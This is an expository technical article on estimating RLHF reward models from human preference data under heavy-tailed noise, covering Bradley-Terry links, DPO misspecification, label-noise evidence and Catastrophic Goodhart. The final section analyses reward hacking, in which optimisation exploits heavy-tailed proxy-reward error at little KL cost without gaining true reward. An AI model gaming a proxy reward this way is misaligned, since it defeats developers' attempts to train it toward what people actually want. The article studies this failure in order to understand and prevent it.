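# Robust Estimation of Rewards from Human Preferences under Heavy-Tailed Noise

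## What is being estimated when a reward is learned from preferences?

Reward learning from human preferences uses statistical methods to turn records of which of two options people prefer into a numerical score for each option, called the reward. Developers of large language models use these methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the fitted reward substitutes for human judgement while a model trains. The fitted reward contains errors, and training a model to score highly tends to produce the responses that the reward overrates most, so the damage depends heavily on how large the largest errors are. Noise is heavy-tailed when very large values occur more often than they would under any exponential distribution. Robust estimation in statistics is the study of estimates that a few extreme or false observations cannot spoil.

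### Comparisons and random utility

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to choose one from each pair, and fit a reward to the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the model to produce responses with a high reward. The model being trained is the policy, π, and the model it starts from is the reference policy, π0.

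Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses, and a mark on the response the annotator chose. For the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", response A might recommend blotting with cold water and response B might recommend bleach, and the annotator marks A. The entry doesn't record how much better A seemed. The choices reflect the true reward, which is the quantity people care about and which nobody observes directly. Fitting a reward model to the choices produces a proxy reward, which is then used in training.

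Estimating rewards from choices requires a model of how people choose. In the random utility model, a person forms an impression of each response equal to its reward plus random noise, and picks the response with the larger impression. The noise represents anything that makes answers to the same question vary, such as haste, mood, or a different annotator. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, trace normally distributed noise to Thurstone's 1927 work and noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, to Luce's 1959 work.

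The reward gap Δ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. The person picks A when the noise on B exceeds the noise on A by less than Δ. The probability of choosing A is therefore F(Δ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise on B minus the noise on A. F is called the link function, and it depends on the assumed noise distribution. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) present the model in this general form in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*.

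### The Bradley-Terry model and its likelihood

Gumbel noise leads to the link function in most common use. A standard Gumbel variable falls below a value c with probability exp(−exp(−c)); Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, treats it under its other name, the Extreme Value Type I distribution. Suppose that the noise on A takes the value e. The person then picks A if the noise on B is below Δ + e, which has probability exp(−exp(−(Δ + e))). Now put t = exp(−e). When e is Gumbel, t follows the exponential distribution with density exp(−t), and the probability just found becomes exp(−t·exp(−Δ)). Averaging over t gives

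P(A preferred) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·exp(−Δ)) · exp(−t) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a gap of 5 gives A a 99.3 per cent chance. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952.

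Fitting means choosing the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. With σ(Δ) short for 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), the log-likelihood of a dataset is the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected response).

Suppose that 100 people compare A with B and 70 prefer A. If Δ is the reward gap between A and B, the log-likelihood is 70·log σ(Δ) + 30·log(1 − σ(Δ)). Its slope in Δ is 70 − 100·σ(Δ), which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.7, so the estimated gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.22, so even 100 answers on one pair leave a wide 95 per cent interval, from roughly 0.42 to 1.27.

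Annotators' answers cannot determine the reward's level or its unit, however many are collected. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so developers set the level by convention, for instance by making the average reward zero. The unit is the scale of the noise. A gap of 0.85 means 0.85 times that scale, so if annotators became twice as erratic, the same difference in quality would appear as a gap half as large.

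Real datasets rarely contain a hundred answers about one pair. Developers instead fit one neural network that maps any prompt and response to a reward, and choose its parameters to maximise the sum above. Sharing parameters lets the network score responses that no annotator has seen, but it also means that a mistake on one comparison can shift the scores of other responses. Error in the fitted reward, meaning the gap between proxy and true reward on a given response, is therefore different from the noise that arises as annotators choose. This error can be large where data are thin, even if every annotator was careful. The behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy is a separate matter, because it depends on which responses the policy finds.

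Some sets of preferences don't fit any reward. Suppose that people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each result alone implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, but the three gaps must sum to zero around the cycle, and these sum to 1.22. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. Fang and colleagues note that the preference probabilities among n options have n(n−1)/2 free values, while the model has n−1. Part of the error in a proxy reward can therefore come from the model's form, and an estimator that keeps that form can't remove it.

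### Direct preference optimisation fits the same likelihood

During reinforcement learning, developers usually maximise the average proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π0. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π0) over responses drawn from the new policy π and is zero when the two policies are identical. If π0 produces two responses with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and π produces them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9·ln(1.8) + 0.1·ln(0.2) ≈ 0.37. The related Rényi divergences can give large probability ratios more weight.

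Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward network. Its derivation starts from the known solution of the penalised problem. If the policy may be any distribution over responses, the best one for a reward r is

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of B from that of A:

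Δ = β·log(π(A)/π0(A)) − β·log(π(B)/π0(B)).

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood and adjusts the policy directly. The statistical problem is the same as before, except that log-probability ratios replace the reward network's output, so an analysis of how a wrong label affects the DPO loss is also an analysis of reward estimation.

Under this formula, even a modest reward gap can change the policy greatly when β is small. For the pair in which A received 70 of 100 votes, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 7/3 when β = 1, and by (7/3)¹⁰, about 4,800, when β = 0.1. The formula also exponentiates any error in the gap, so a small β magnifies the error's effect too.

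The equivalence holds only if the policy can express every distribution over responses. A language model can't, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then picks, from the rewards the policy can express, the one whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In their example, three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable number θ and gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Near the starting point θ = 0, the policy can express only rewards that are multiples of (1, −1, 0). If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO matches the difference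 between their true rewards and ends close to (1, −1, 0). This gives the lowest score to the second response, which is the best of the three, and the average true reward falls below that of the reference policy.

The comparisons in this example are unlimited in number and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so robustness to bad data would not help. Gopalan and colleagues work with large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point, and the one-parameter policy is an extreme case. The part of the DPO analysis that carries over to reward estimation concerns the loss, but the set of rewards a policy can represent may differ from the set a separate reward network can represent.

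### Light tails and heavy tails

A reward function is a fixed rule, but the reward of a response drawn at random from a policy is a random variable, and so is the error in that reward. The tail of such a variable X describes how fast the probability that X exceeds x falls as x grows. The tail is light if the moment-generating function (MGF), the expectation of exp(tX), is finite for some positive t, and heavy if it is infinite for every positive t. An exponential variable with mean 1 has a light tail, because its MGF is the integral of exp(tx)·exp(−x), which equals 1/(1−t) for t below 1. A variable with tail exp(−√x) has a heavy tail, because tx outgrows √x for every positive t, which makes the MGF infinite.

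A random variable X is heavy-tailed if its moment generating function, E[exp(tX)], is infinite for every t > 0. Nair, Wierman and Zwart prove in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that this is equivalent to having a tail that falls more slowly than every exponential. They also warn that other fields use the term only for power laws, or for infinite variance. The definition covers large positive values of X, and applying it to −X covers large negative ones. The Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry model is light-tailed in this sense, because its probability of exceeding a large c is close to exp(−c).

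Much of statistical theory assumes a finite moment generating function (MGF). For any positive t, the probability that X exceeds x is at most exp(−tx) times the MGF at t, and many guarantees about averages start from this inequality. If the MGF is infinite at t, the inequality still holds but places no limit on the probability.

The table gives the probability of exceeding four thresholds under two light-tailed distributions (the normal and the exponential) and two heavy-tailed ones.

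| Threshold | Standard normal | Exponential, tail exp(−x) | Weibull, tail exp(−√x) | Power law, tail 1/x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0067 | 0.107 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000045 | 0.042 | 0.01 |
| 100 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.000045 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000001 |

About one draw in a million exceeds 4.8 for the normal, 14 for the exponential, 191 for this Weibull and 1,000 for the power law. The Weibull tail is higher than the power law's up to a threshold of about 74, and lower beyond it. One draw in a thousand exceeds 48 under the Weibull and 32 under the power law, so someone looking at a sample of a thousand rewards could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Weibull has the heavier tail.

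Heavy tails can arise from ordinary distributions. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, point out that the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, and so is the product of three independent normal variables.

### The sub-Weibull index

Theorems need a measure of how heavy a tail may be. A variable X is sub-Weibull with index θ if, for some scale K,

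P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for all t ≥ 0.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. Variables with an index of 2 are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall at least as fast as a normal tail of some scale, and variables with an index of 1 are sub-exponential. An index below 1 allows heavy tails; the Weibull in the table has index 1/2. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues, 2019) uses the reverse convention, in which a larger index means a heavier tail and sub-Gaussian variables have an index of 1/2.

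The condition is an upper bound, so the classes are nested. A normal variable, for example, also satisfies it with index 1/2. Bounded variables satisfy it for every index, so an annotator's answer coded as 0 or 1 has no heavy tail.

Power laws lie outside every sub-Weibull class. Zhang and Wei (2021), in *Sharper Sub-Weibull Concentrations*, show that the expectation of |X|^k for a sub-Weibull variable is at most 2·K^k·Γ(k/θ + 1), where Γ is the gamma function. Every moment of a sub-Weibull variable is therefore finite, whereas a power law with tail 1/x² has infinite variance. The lognormal distribution is also excluded, even though all its moments are finite, because its tail falls too slowly for any θ. A theorem that assumes a sub-Weibull reward gives no guarantee for a reward with a power-law or lognormal tail.

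### What makes an estimator robust

An ordinary average is a poor summary of heavy-tailed data. Foss and colleagues explain that, for nearly all heavy-tailed distributions met in practice, a sum of independent terms becomes very large essentially only when a single term is very large. For example, if 99 observations equal 1 and one equals 1,000, the mean is 10.99 and the median is 1.

A robust estimator stays close to the right answer when a small part of the data breaks the assumptions, or when the data have heavier tails than the standard theory permits. The assumptions often fail because of contamination, meaning that a fraction of the data comes from another source. In the example of 70 votes out of 100, suppose that faulty software reverses one answer in ten. The expected share for A drops to 66 per cent and the fitted gap drops from 0.85 to 0.66. A million more answers from the same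 software would only concentrate the estimate more tightly around 0.66. With heavy tails, the average can be unstable even if every observation is genuine. Zhang and Wei study estimators that use a logarithm to reduce the influence of large observations, and they derive confidence regions for them without assuming a finite variance.

Robustness reduces precision when the data are clean. On normal data, the median needs about 57 per cent more observations than the mean to be equally precise. Statisticians judge this trade-off partly by the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes as one adds a little bad data of a given kind.

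## Where can heavy-tailed noise enter when each answer is only A or B?

An answer of A or B has no heavy tail of its own. Heavy tails can still affect the estimate, because the quantities behind each answer have no upper limit, and neither does the reward that developers fit to the answers. They can enter in four ways:

- The impressions that annotators form of the responses may contain heavy-tailed noise, which changes the link function.
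- Annotators may mislabel pairs in which one response is far better than the other.
- The numerical features that represent responses inside a reward model, or the gradients used in training it, may take extreme values.
- The data may include numbers as well as choices, such as ratings or the scores of another reward model, and these can have heavy tails of their own.

### Heavy-tailed noise in the impressions

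In the random utility model, the better of two responses loses when the noise favours the worse one by more than the reward gap. The error rate at a gap Δ is therefore the tail probability that the noise on the gap exceeds Δ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this error rate falls almost exactly as exp(−Δ) when Δ is large.

The standard Cauchy distribution has a much heavier tail. Its density, 1/(π(1 + x²)), is bell-shaped, but the probability of exceeding a large x falls only as 1/(πx), and the distribution has no mean. If the noise on each response is Cauchy with scale 1/2, the difference between two independent noises is standard Cauchy. The link function becomes

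P(A preferred) = 1/2 + arctan(Δ)/π.

At a gap of 1, this gives the better response a 75 per cent chance of winning, close to the 73 per cent under Bradley-Terry. At a gap of 10, the better response loses 3.2 per cent of the time, about 700 times as often as under Bradley-Terry (0.0045 per cent).

To fit a reward, we run the calculation backwards and estimate the gap from the share of votes. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 people prefer A. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is ln(999), or about 6.9, and the Cauchy estimate is tan(0.499π), or about 318.

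The choice of unit doesn't explain this difference, because the table below gives each gap as a multiple of the gap at which 75 per cent of people prefer the better response. Rescaling the noise would therefore leave the entries unchanged. Student's t with three degrees of freedom is a bell-shaped distribution whose tail falls as 1/x³.

| Noise on the gap | Gap at 90% preference | Gap at 99% | Gap at 99.9% |
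|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 2.1 | 5.9 | 13.4 |
| Cauchy | 3.1 | 31.8 | 318 |

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) notes that the Gumbel noise behind the Bradley-Terry model has slightly heavier tails than normal noise and so allows more aberrant choices. The first two rows show that this difference is small compared with a change to Cauchy noise.

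A heavy-tailed noise model therefore produces more spread-out rewards from the same answers. When large noise is common, only a very large reward gap can explain why nearly everyone agrees. Large gaps also become harder to estimate. If one more person out of the 1,000 had chosen B, the Bradley-Terry estimate would fall from 6.9 to 6.2, but the Cauchy estimate would fall from 318 to 159. A developer who adopts a heavy-tailed link to limit the influence of wrong labels would therefore train the policy on more extreme rewards.

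Heavy-tailed noise can arise when the scale of the noise varies from one decision to the next, as in one of the models Chen and Liu review. Suppose that 95 per cent of answers carry ordinary Bradley-Terry noise and 5 per cent carry noise 20 times as large, perhaps because the annotator was barely reading. The larger noise raises the error rate only from 25 to 26 per cent at a gap of 1.1, but from 0.0045 to 1.9 per cent at a gap of 10. This mixture is strictly still light-tailed, but over the gaps likely in practice it behaves much like a heavy-tailed distribution. If the scale has no upper limit, the result can be a true power law. For instance, normal noise whose variance follows an inverse-gamma distribution has a Student's t distribution overall.

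### Comparisons alone do not fix the tail of the reward

The spread of the fitted reward depends on the link, so it matters whether we can infer the link from the data. If an annotator makes no errors, each comparison shows only which response has the higher reward, and any increasing transformation of the reward gives the same orderings. For example, if the rewards of sampled responses are normally distributed, their exponentials are lognormal, and therefore heavy-tailed, but the two rewards rank every pair identically.

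Ge and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. From randomly drawn, error-free comparisons, a learner can efficiently predict the answers to new comparisons, but for many data distributions it can't recover the weights from any reasonable number of comparisons. Ge and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that the weights can be recovered when the answers contain Bradley-Terry noise and the features vary enough. Noise helps because the frequency of reversals depends on the size of the reward gap, but estimating the gap from that frequency requires knowing the link function.

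Repeated answers on overlapping pairs can also provide information about an unknown link, provided that it is the same for every pair. Suppose that A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time. The two reward gaps must then be equal, whatever the link. The gap between A and C is twice as large, so how often A beats C gives another point on the link function. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 90 per cent and the Cauchy model 85 per cent. Their predictions can differ by a much larger factor in a longer chain. If each of eleven responses beats the next 75 per cent of the time, the last should beat the first in 3.2 per cent of comparisons under the Cauchy model and 0.0017 per cent under Bradley-Terry. With enough such data, one could trace the link and determine the reward up to its level and unit.

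Preference datasets for language models rarely allow this. Most pairs have only one answer, and if each response appears in only one pair, there are no chains. Without chains, replacing every large Bradley-Terry gap g with a Cauchy gap of about exp(g)/π hardly changes the probability of each answer. Suppose the Bradley-Terry gaps in a dataset exceed g with probability exp(−g), a light tail. The corresponding Cauchy gaps exceed a large x with probability of about 1/(πx), a power law with an infinite mean, so the same answers are compatible with both a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution of gaps.

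A reward network adds some information by tying together the scores of responses that share features, but the result depends on the network's form. Fang and colleagues point to a 2026 model by Song and colleagues that doesn't assume a particular link, and Chen and Liu cite econometric methods that make no assumption about the error distribution. Such methods can estimate the link only over the range of gaps where the data contain enough reversals. Beyond that range, the tail of the reward still comes from an assumption.

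### Wrong labels on pairs with a large gap

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines two kinds of noisy answer that differ mainly at large gaps. In the first, a fixed share ε of labels flips at random, as might happen if annotators sometimes press the wrong button. In the second, people are uncertain and choose the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the gap and a larger ω means more uncertainty. If ω doubles from 1 to 2, the error rate is 0.67 per cent at a gap of 10 and keeps falling exponentially as the gap grows. With random flips at ε = 0.1, the error rate is 10 per cent at gaps of both 10 and 100.

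Random flips are equivalent to an extreme form of heavy-tailed noise. With flips added to the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A wins is

(1 − ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(Δ).

The same formula results if the noise on the gap is logistic with probability 1 − 2ε and otherwise infinite, favouring A and B equally often. The error rate then never falls below ε, whereas under Cauchy noise it tends to zero as the gap grows. With ε = 0.1, no response can win more than 90 per cent of the time, so a Bradley-Terry fit to plentiful answers on one pair gives an estimated gap of at most ln 9, or about 2.2, however large the true gap is.

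### Extreme features and scores

In the simplest reward model, the reward is a weighted sum of the features of a response. When a developer maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood, each comparison pulls the weights by

(1 − σ(Δ)) · (features of the chosen response − features of the rejected response),

where Δ is the current reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The first factor lies between 0 and 1, but the second can be of any size. A comparison whose features differ by 1,000 can outweigh hundreds of comparisons whose features differ by 1, even if the annotator labelled it correctly.

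Ge and colleagues rule out extreme feature values by assuming that every feature lies between 0 and 1. Normalisation layers in modern language models similarly limit the size of internal features. Im and Li measured the final-layer vectors of the open model Llama-3.1-8B after normalisation and found an average length of 139.6, with a standard deviation below 1 per cent of that average. Two vectors of this length can differ by at most about 280, so a reward that is a weighted sum of these features has little exposure to extreme feature values. Training usually changes earlier layers too, and the measurement doesn't show whether their gradients are extreme.

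Heavy tails can also enter through numerical data such as reward-model scores, which have no fixed limits, unlike ratings from 1 to 5. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders, using Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. When a user requested a singer's home address, the models scored a refusal above a response that supplied an address, with an average score gap of 9.16. The standard deviation of the gap across the ten models was small for most response pairs but large for a few. Wang and colleagues call this pattern long-tailed, although they don't fit a distribution to it. This variation is in the fitted reward and can arise even if the noise in the answers is light-tailed. Whether the scores of deployed reward models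 have heavy tails is a separate empirical question.

### How noisy are human answers?

Wang and colleagues cite two agreement rates. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63 per cent of comparisons, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent. If two people each err independently on a share e of comparisons, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 63 per cent then implies an error rate of about 24.5 per cent each, and 72.6 per cent implies about 16 per cent. This calculation treats every disagreement as an error, although people may want different things from a response.

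Asking the same person the same question again avoids that problem. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people make the same risky choice, such as between two gambles, about 75 to 85 per cent of the time on average. By the same formula, that implies an error rate of 8 to 15 per cent per answer. Gambles differ from written responses, so these figures are only a rough guide to how consistently a person would compare two texts.

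Many papers repeat a noise rate of over 25 per cent for the HH data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) attributes this figure to three earlier papers. One of them, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used the HH data in experiments, but its March 2024 version does not give the figure. Another, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), deliberately created wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 40 per cent of pairs.

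The remaining paper, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), is an audit of response quality in the HH data and gives no error rate for the preference labels. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 responses that crowd workers had preferred as the more harmless of two, and judged 43.7 per cent harmful, 44.5 per cent unhelpful and 11.8 per cent acceptable. A harmful response can still be the right choice if the alternative was worse, and they say that this is why workers chose the harmful ones. Wu and colleagues also distinguish low-quality responses from wrong preference labels.

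The 25 per cent figure appears to come from Wang and colleagues, whom Im and Li cite for it. In about 25 per cent of the training pairs, the ten reward models gave the rejected response a higher average score than the chosen one. Nobody relabelled these pairs by hand. The figure measures how often the models' ranking contradicted the labels they had trained on, so it doesn't count any wrong labels the models may have learned. Even if all of these labels contradict the true ordering, they needn't indicate heavy tails or contamination, because ordinary Bradley-Terry noise gives a quarter of the labels to the worse response when every reward gap is 1.1.

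Fujisawa and colleagues also estimated the share of wrong labels in the HH data, using a robust variant of DPO and a small language model, Phi-2. They too obtained about 25 per cent. When they tested the method on film reviews after flipping 40 per cent of the labels, it estimated 24 per cent at its default setting and between 25 and 44 per cent at other settings. On a dialogue dataset, its estimates were close to the true rate. The two 25 per cent results support each other only weakly, because both come from models fitted to the labels in question. Fujisawa and colleagues also cite studies that put the noise in preference datasets at 20 to 40 per cent.

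### Do errors persist at large gaps?

An overall error rate doesn't show which pairs the errors fall on. Two annotators would agree 63 per cent of the time if each erred independently on 24.5 per cent of pairs, however different the responses were. They would also agree 63 per cent of the time if both guessed on the same 74 per cent of pairs and never erred on the others. In that case, there may be no errors when the responses differ greatly.

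The most direct evidence comes from a check by Wang and colleagues against labels from OpenAI's GPT-4. They sorted held-out comparisons by the ten reward models' average margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) and divided them into groups of 500.

| Group of 500 comparisons | Agreement between the original labels and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Highest margins | 95.6% |
| Margins near zero | 54.4% |
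| Lowest margins | 16.4% |

In the lowest group, the reward models scored the response that the annotator had rejected much higher than the chosen one, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 83.6 per cent of pairs. So some labels do seem to be wrong on pairs with a large estimated gap. For one question about how to study for a test, the chosen response scored 5.86 below the rejected one. But a few such cases are compatible with light-tailed noise, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse response a 0.28 per cent chance of winning at that gap, and the HH data contain about 161,000 comparisons, according to Shen and colleagues.

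The group with the lowest margins can't be used to estimate an error rate at large gaps, because it consists of pairs whose labels contradict the models. To estimate the rate at a gap of 5, one would compare the number of pairs with margins near −5 with the number near +5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio should be about 1 to 150. But the result would be hard to interpret, because the reward models were trained with a Bradley-Terry link on labels of the same kind. GPT-4 isn't accurate enough to measure the error rate either. It disagreed with 4.4 per cent of the labels in the group with the highest margins, where its own mistakes could easily hide a human error rate of one in a thousand.

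Theories of label noise make opposite assumptions about where errors fall. In the random utility models that Ge and colleagues study, errors are most common when two responses are nearly tied. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a model of the clean data would give the flipped labels almost no probability, so the errors fall on pairs with a large reward gap. The HH data they inspected only partly fit that assumption. Among the comparisons their method removed, they often found requests that a chatbot should refuse, where both responses supplied the information. An annotator asked to pick the more harmless of two such responses may well find them nearly tied.

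None of these studies directly measures the tail of the latent noise, and the literature seems to lack such a measurement. It would require many answers at several large gaps, because a heavy tail and carelessness can produce the same error rate at a single gap. At a gap of 10, for example, Cauchy noise and a constant misclick rate of 3.2 per cent produce equally many errors. At a gap of 20, the error rate from Cauchy noise falls to 1.6 per cent, while the misclick rate is unchanged.

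## What goes wrong when a reward with heavy-tailed error is optimised?

The harm a fitted reward does in training depends on the tail of its error, whatever caused the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward of a response as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and examines whether a KL penalty can protect the true reward.

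Suppose the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, but the true reward is light-tailed. Some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL divergence from the reference policy close to zero, while their average true reward is no better than the reference policy's. If the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

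Kwa and colleagues call the bad outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the gap between goal and measure is critical. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart is closer to the weak form, because the true reward ends up at its starting value.

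### A large rise in reward at a small KL cost

Suppose that the proxy reward of a response from the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. One response in a trillion then scores more than a million. Now construct a policy that produces these responses with probability 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻¹², and leaves the relative probabilities within this group, and among all other responses, unchanged. Each response in the group scores at least a million, so the mean reward rises by at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁶ = 100. (The group's average score is in fact two million, so the rise is about 200.) The KL divergence from the reference policy is

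10⁻⁴·ln(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁴)·ln((1 − 10⁻⁴)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.0017 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. Raising the mean of a normal reward by m standard deviations costs at least m²/2 nats, so the same 0.0017 nats can move it by only 0.06 standard deviations.

The KL divergence required falls further if the policy shifts probability to rarer and more extreme responses. The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, needed to raise the probability of exceeding a threshold t to 100/t, which adds roughly 100 or more to the mean.

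| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Cost, tail 1/x² | Cost, tail exp(−√x) | Cost, tail exp(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 0.13 | 0.94 | 100 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 | 0.099 | 100 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000024 | 0.0032 | 100 |

The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (100/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of exceeding the threshold t. Under an exponential tail, ln(1/p) equals t, so the divergence stays near 100 nats however high the threshold. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to prove the general result, and they also prove the converse, that a limit on the KL divergence limits the mean of any light-tailed reward. With the exponential tail, raising the mean by 100 requires a KL divergence of at least about 95 nats.

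If the true reward is normal under the reference policy, a policy 0.0017 nats away can change its mean by at most 0.06 standard deviations in either direction. Almost all of the rise of 200 in the example must then be error. This holds even if the error depends on the true reward.

The construction still applies to a language model, even though the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then calculate the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. The KL divergence between the two policies' responses equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions, so it is the same as in the table.

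### What the penalised objective does under each kind of tail

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is π0·exp(U/β)/Z. The factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so when the error X is independent of the true reward V, the policy raises both. If both are normal, with standard deviations of 2 for the true reward and 1 for the error, the mean true reward rises by 4/β and the mean error by 1/β. Four fifths of the gain in proxy reward is then a gain in true reward, however weak the penalty.

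With a heavy-tailed proxy reward U, this best policy doesn't exist. The constant Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the reference policy. This is the moment generating function of U at 1/β, which is infinite for every β. Policies can then make the average reward minus the penalty arbitrarily large.

The same problem can arise with an exponential tail. If the proxy reward is exponential with mean 1, Z is infinite when β is 1 or less. Kwa and colleagues state their favourable theorem for light tails in general, but it takes a limit as β goes to zero, which only makes sense if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.

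### Keeping only responses with a high proxy reward

Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results for a simpler kind of optimisation, which samples responses from the reference policy and keeps only those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward and has a heavy, fairly regular tail. They also assume that the tail of the true reward is so much lighter that, even multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, it becomes negligible relative to the tail of the error as t rises. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the average over all responses as t rises.

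Suppose that the true reward is standard normal, that the independent error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, and that we keep only responses whose estimated reward, the sum of the two, exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 100, a response with a true reward of 3 needs an error above 97, which is only 6 per cent likelier than the error above 100 needed by a response with a true reward of 0. Selection therefore hardly favours good responses. The average true reward of the responses kept is about 0.21 at a threshold of 10 and 0.02 at a threshold of 100. If the error is also standard normal, the average is about 5.1 at a threshold of 10 and 50 at a threshold of 100.

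Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail falls faster than every exponential, the survivors' average true reward grows without limit. The proof again assumes that the error is independent of the true reward and that the true reward has no upper limit.

### Dependence between error and true reward

In practice, the error is unlikely to be independent of the true reward, and without independence, light tails do not guarantee that the true reward keeps rising with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both tails are light, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. But a proxy reward above 6 is over a million times as likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error as from a response whose true reward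 is that high. Kwa and colleagues state that, as the proxy threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses above it tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, because the better mediocre responses need less error to pass the threshold, but in either case the average true reward stops growing.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that dependence between the goal and the discrepancy doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's effect when both are light-tailed. In this example, dependence alone stops the true reward from growing, so the paper's result must rest on other conditions or another measure of failure.

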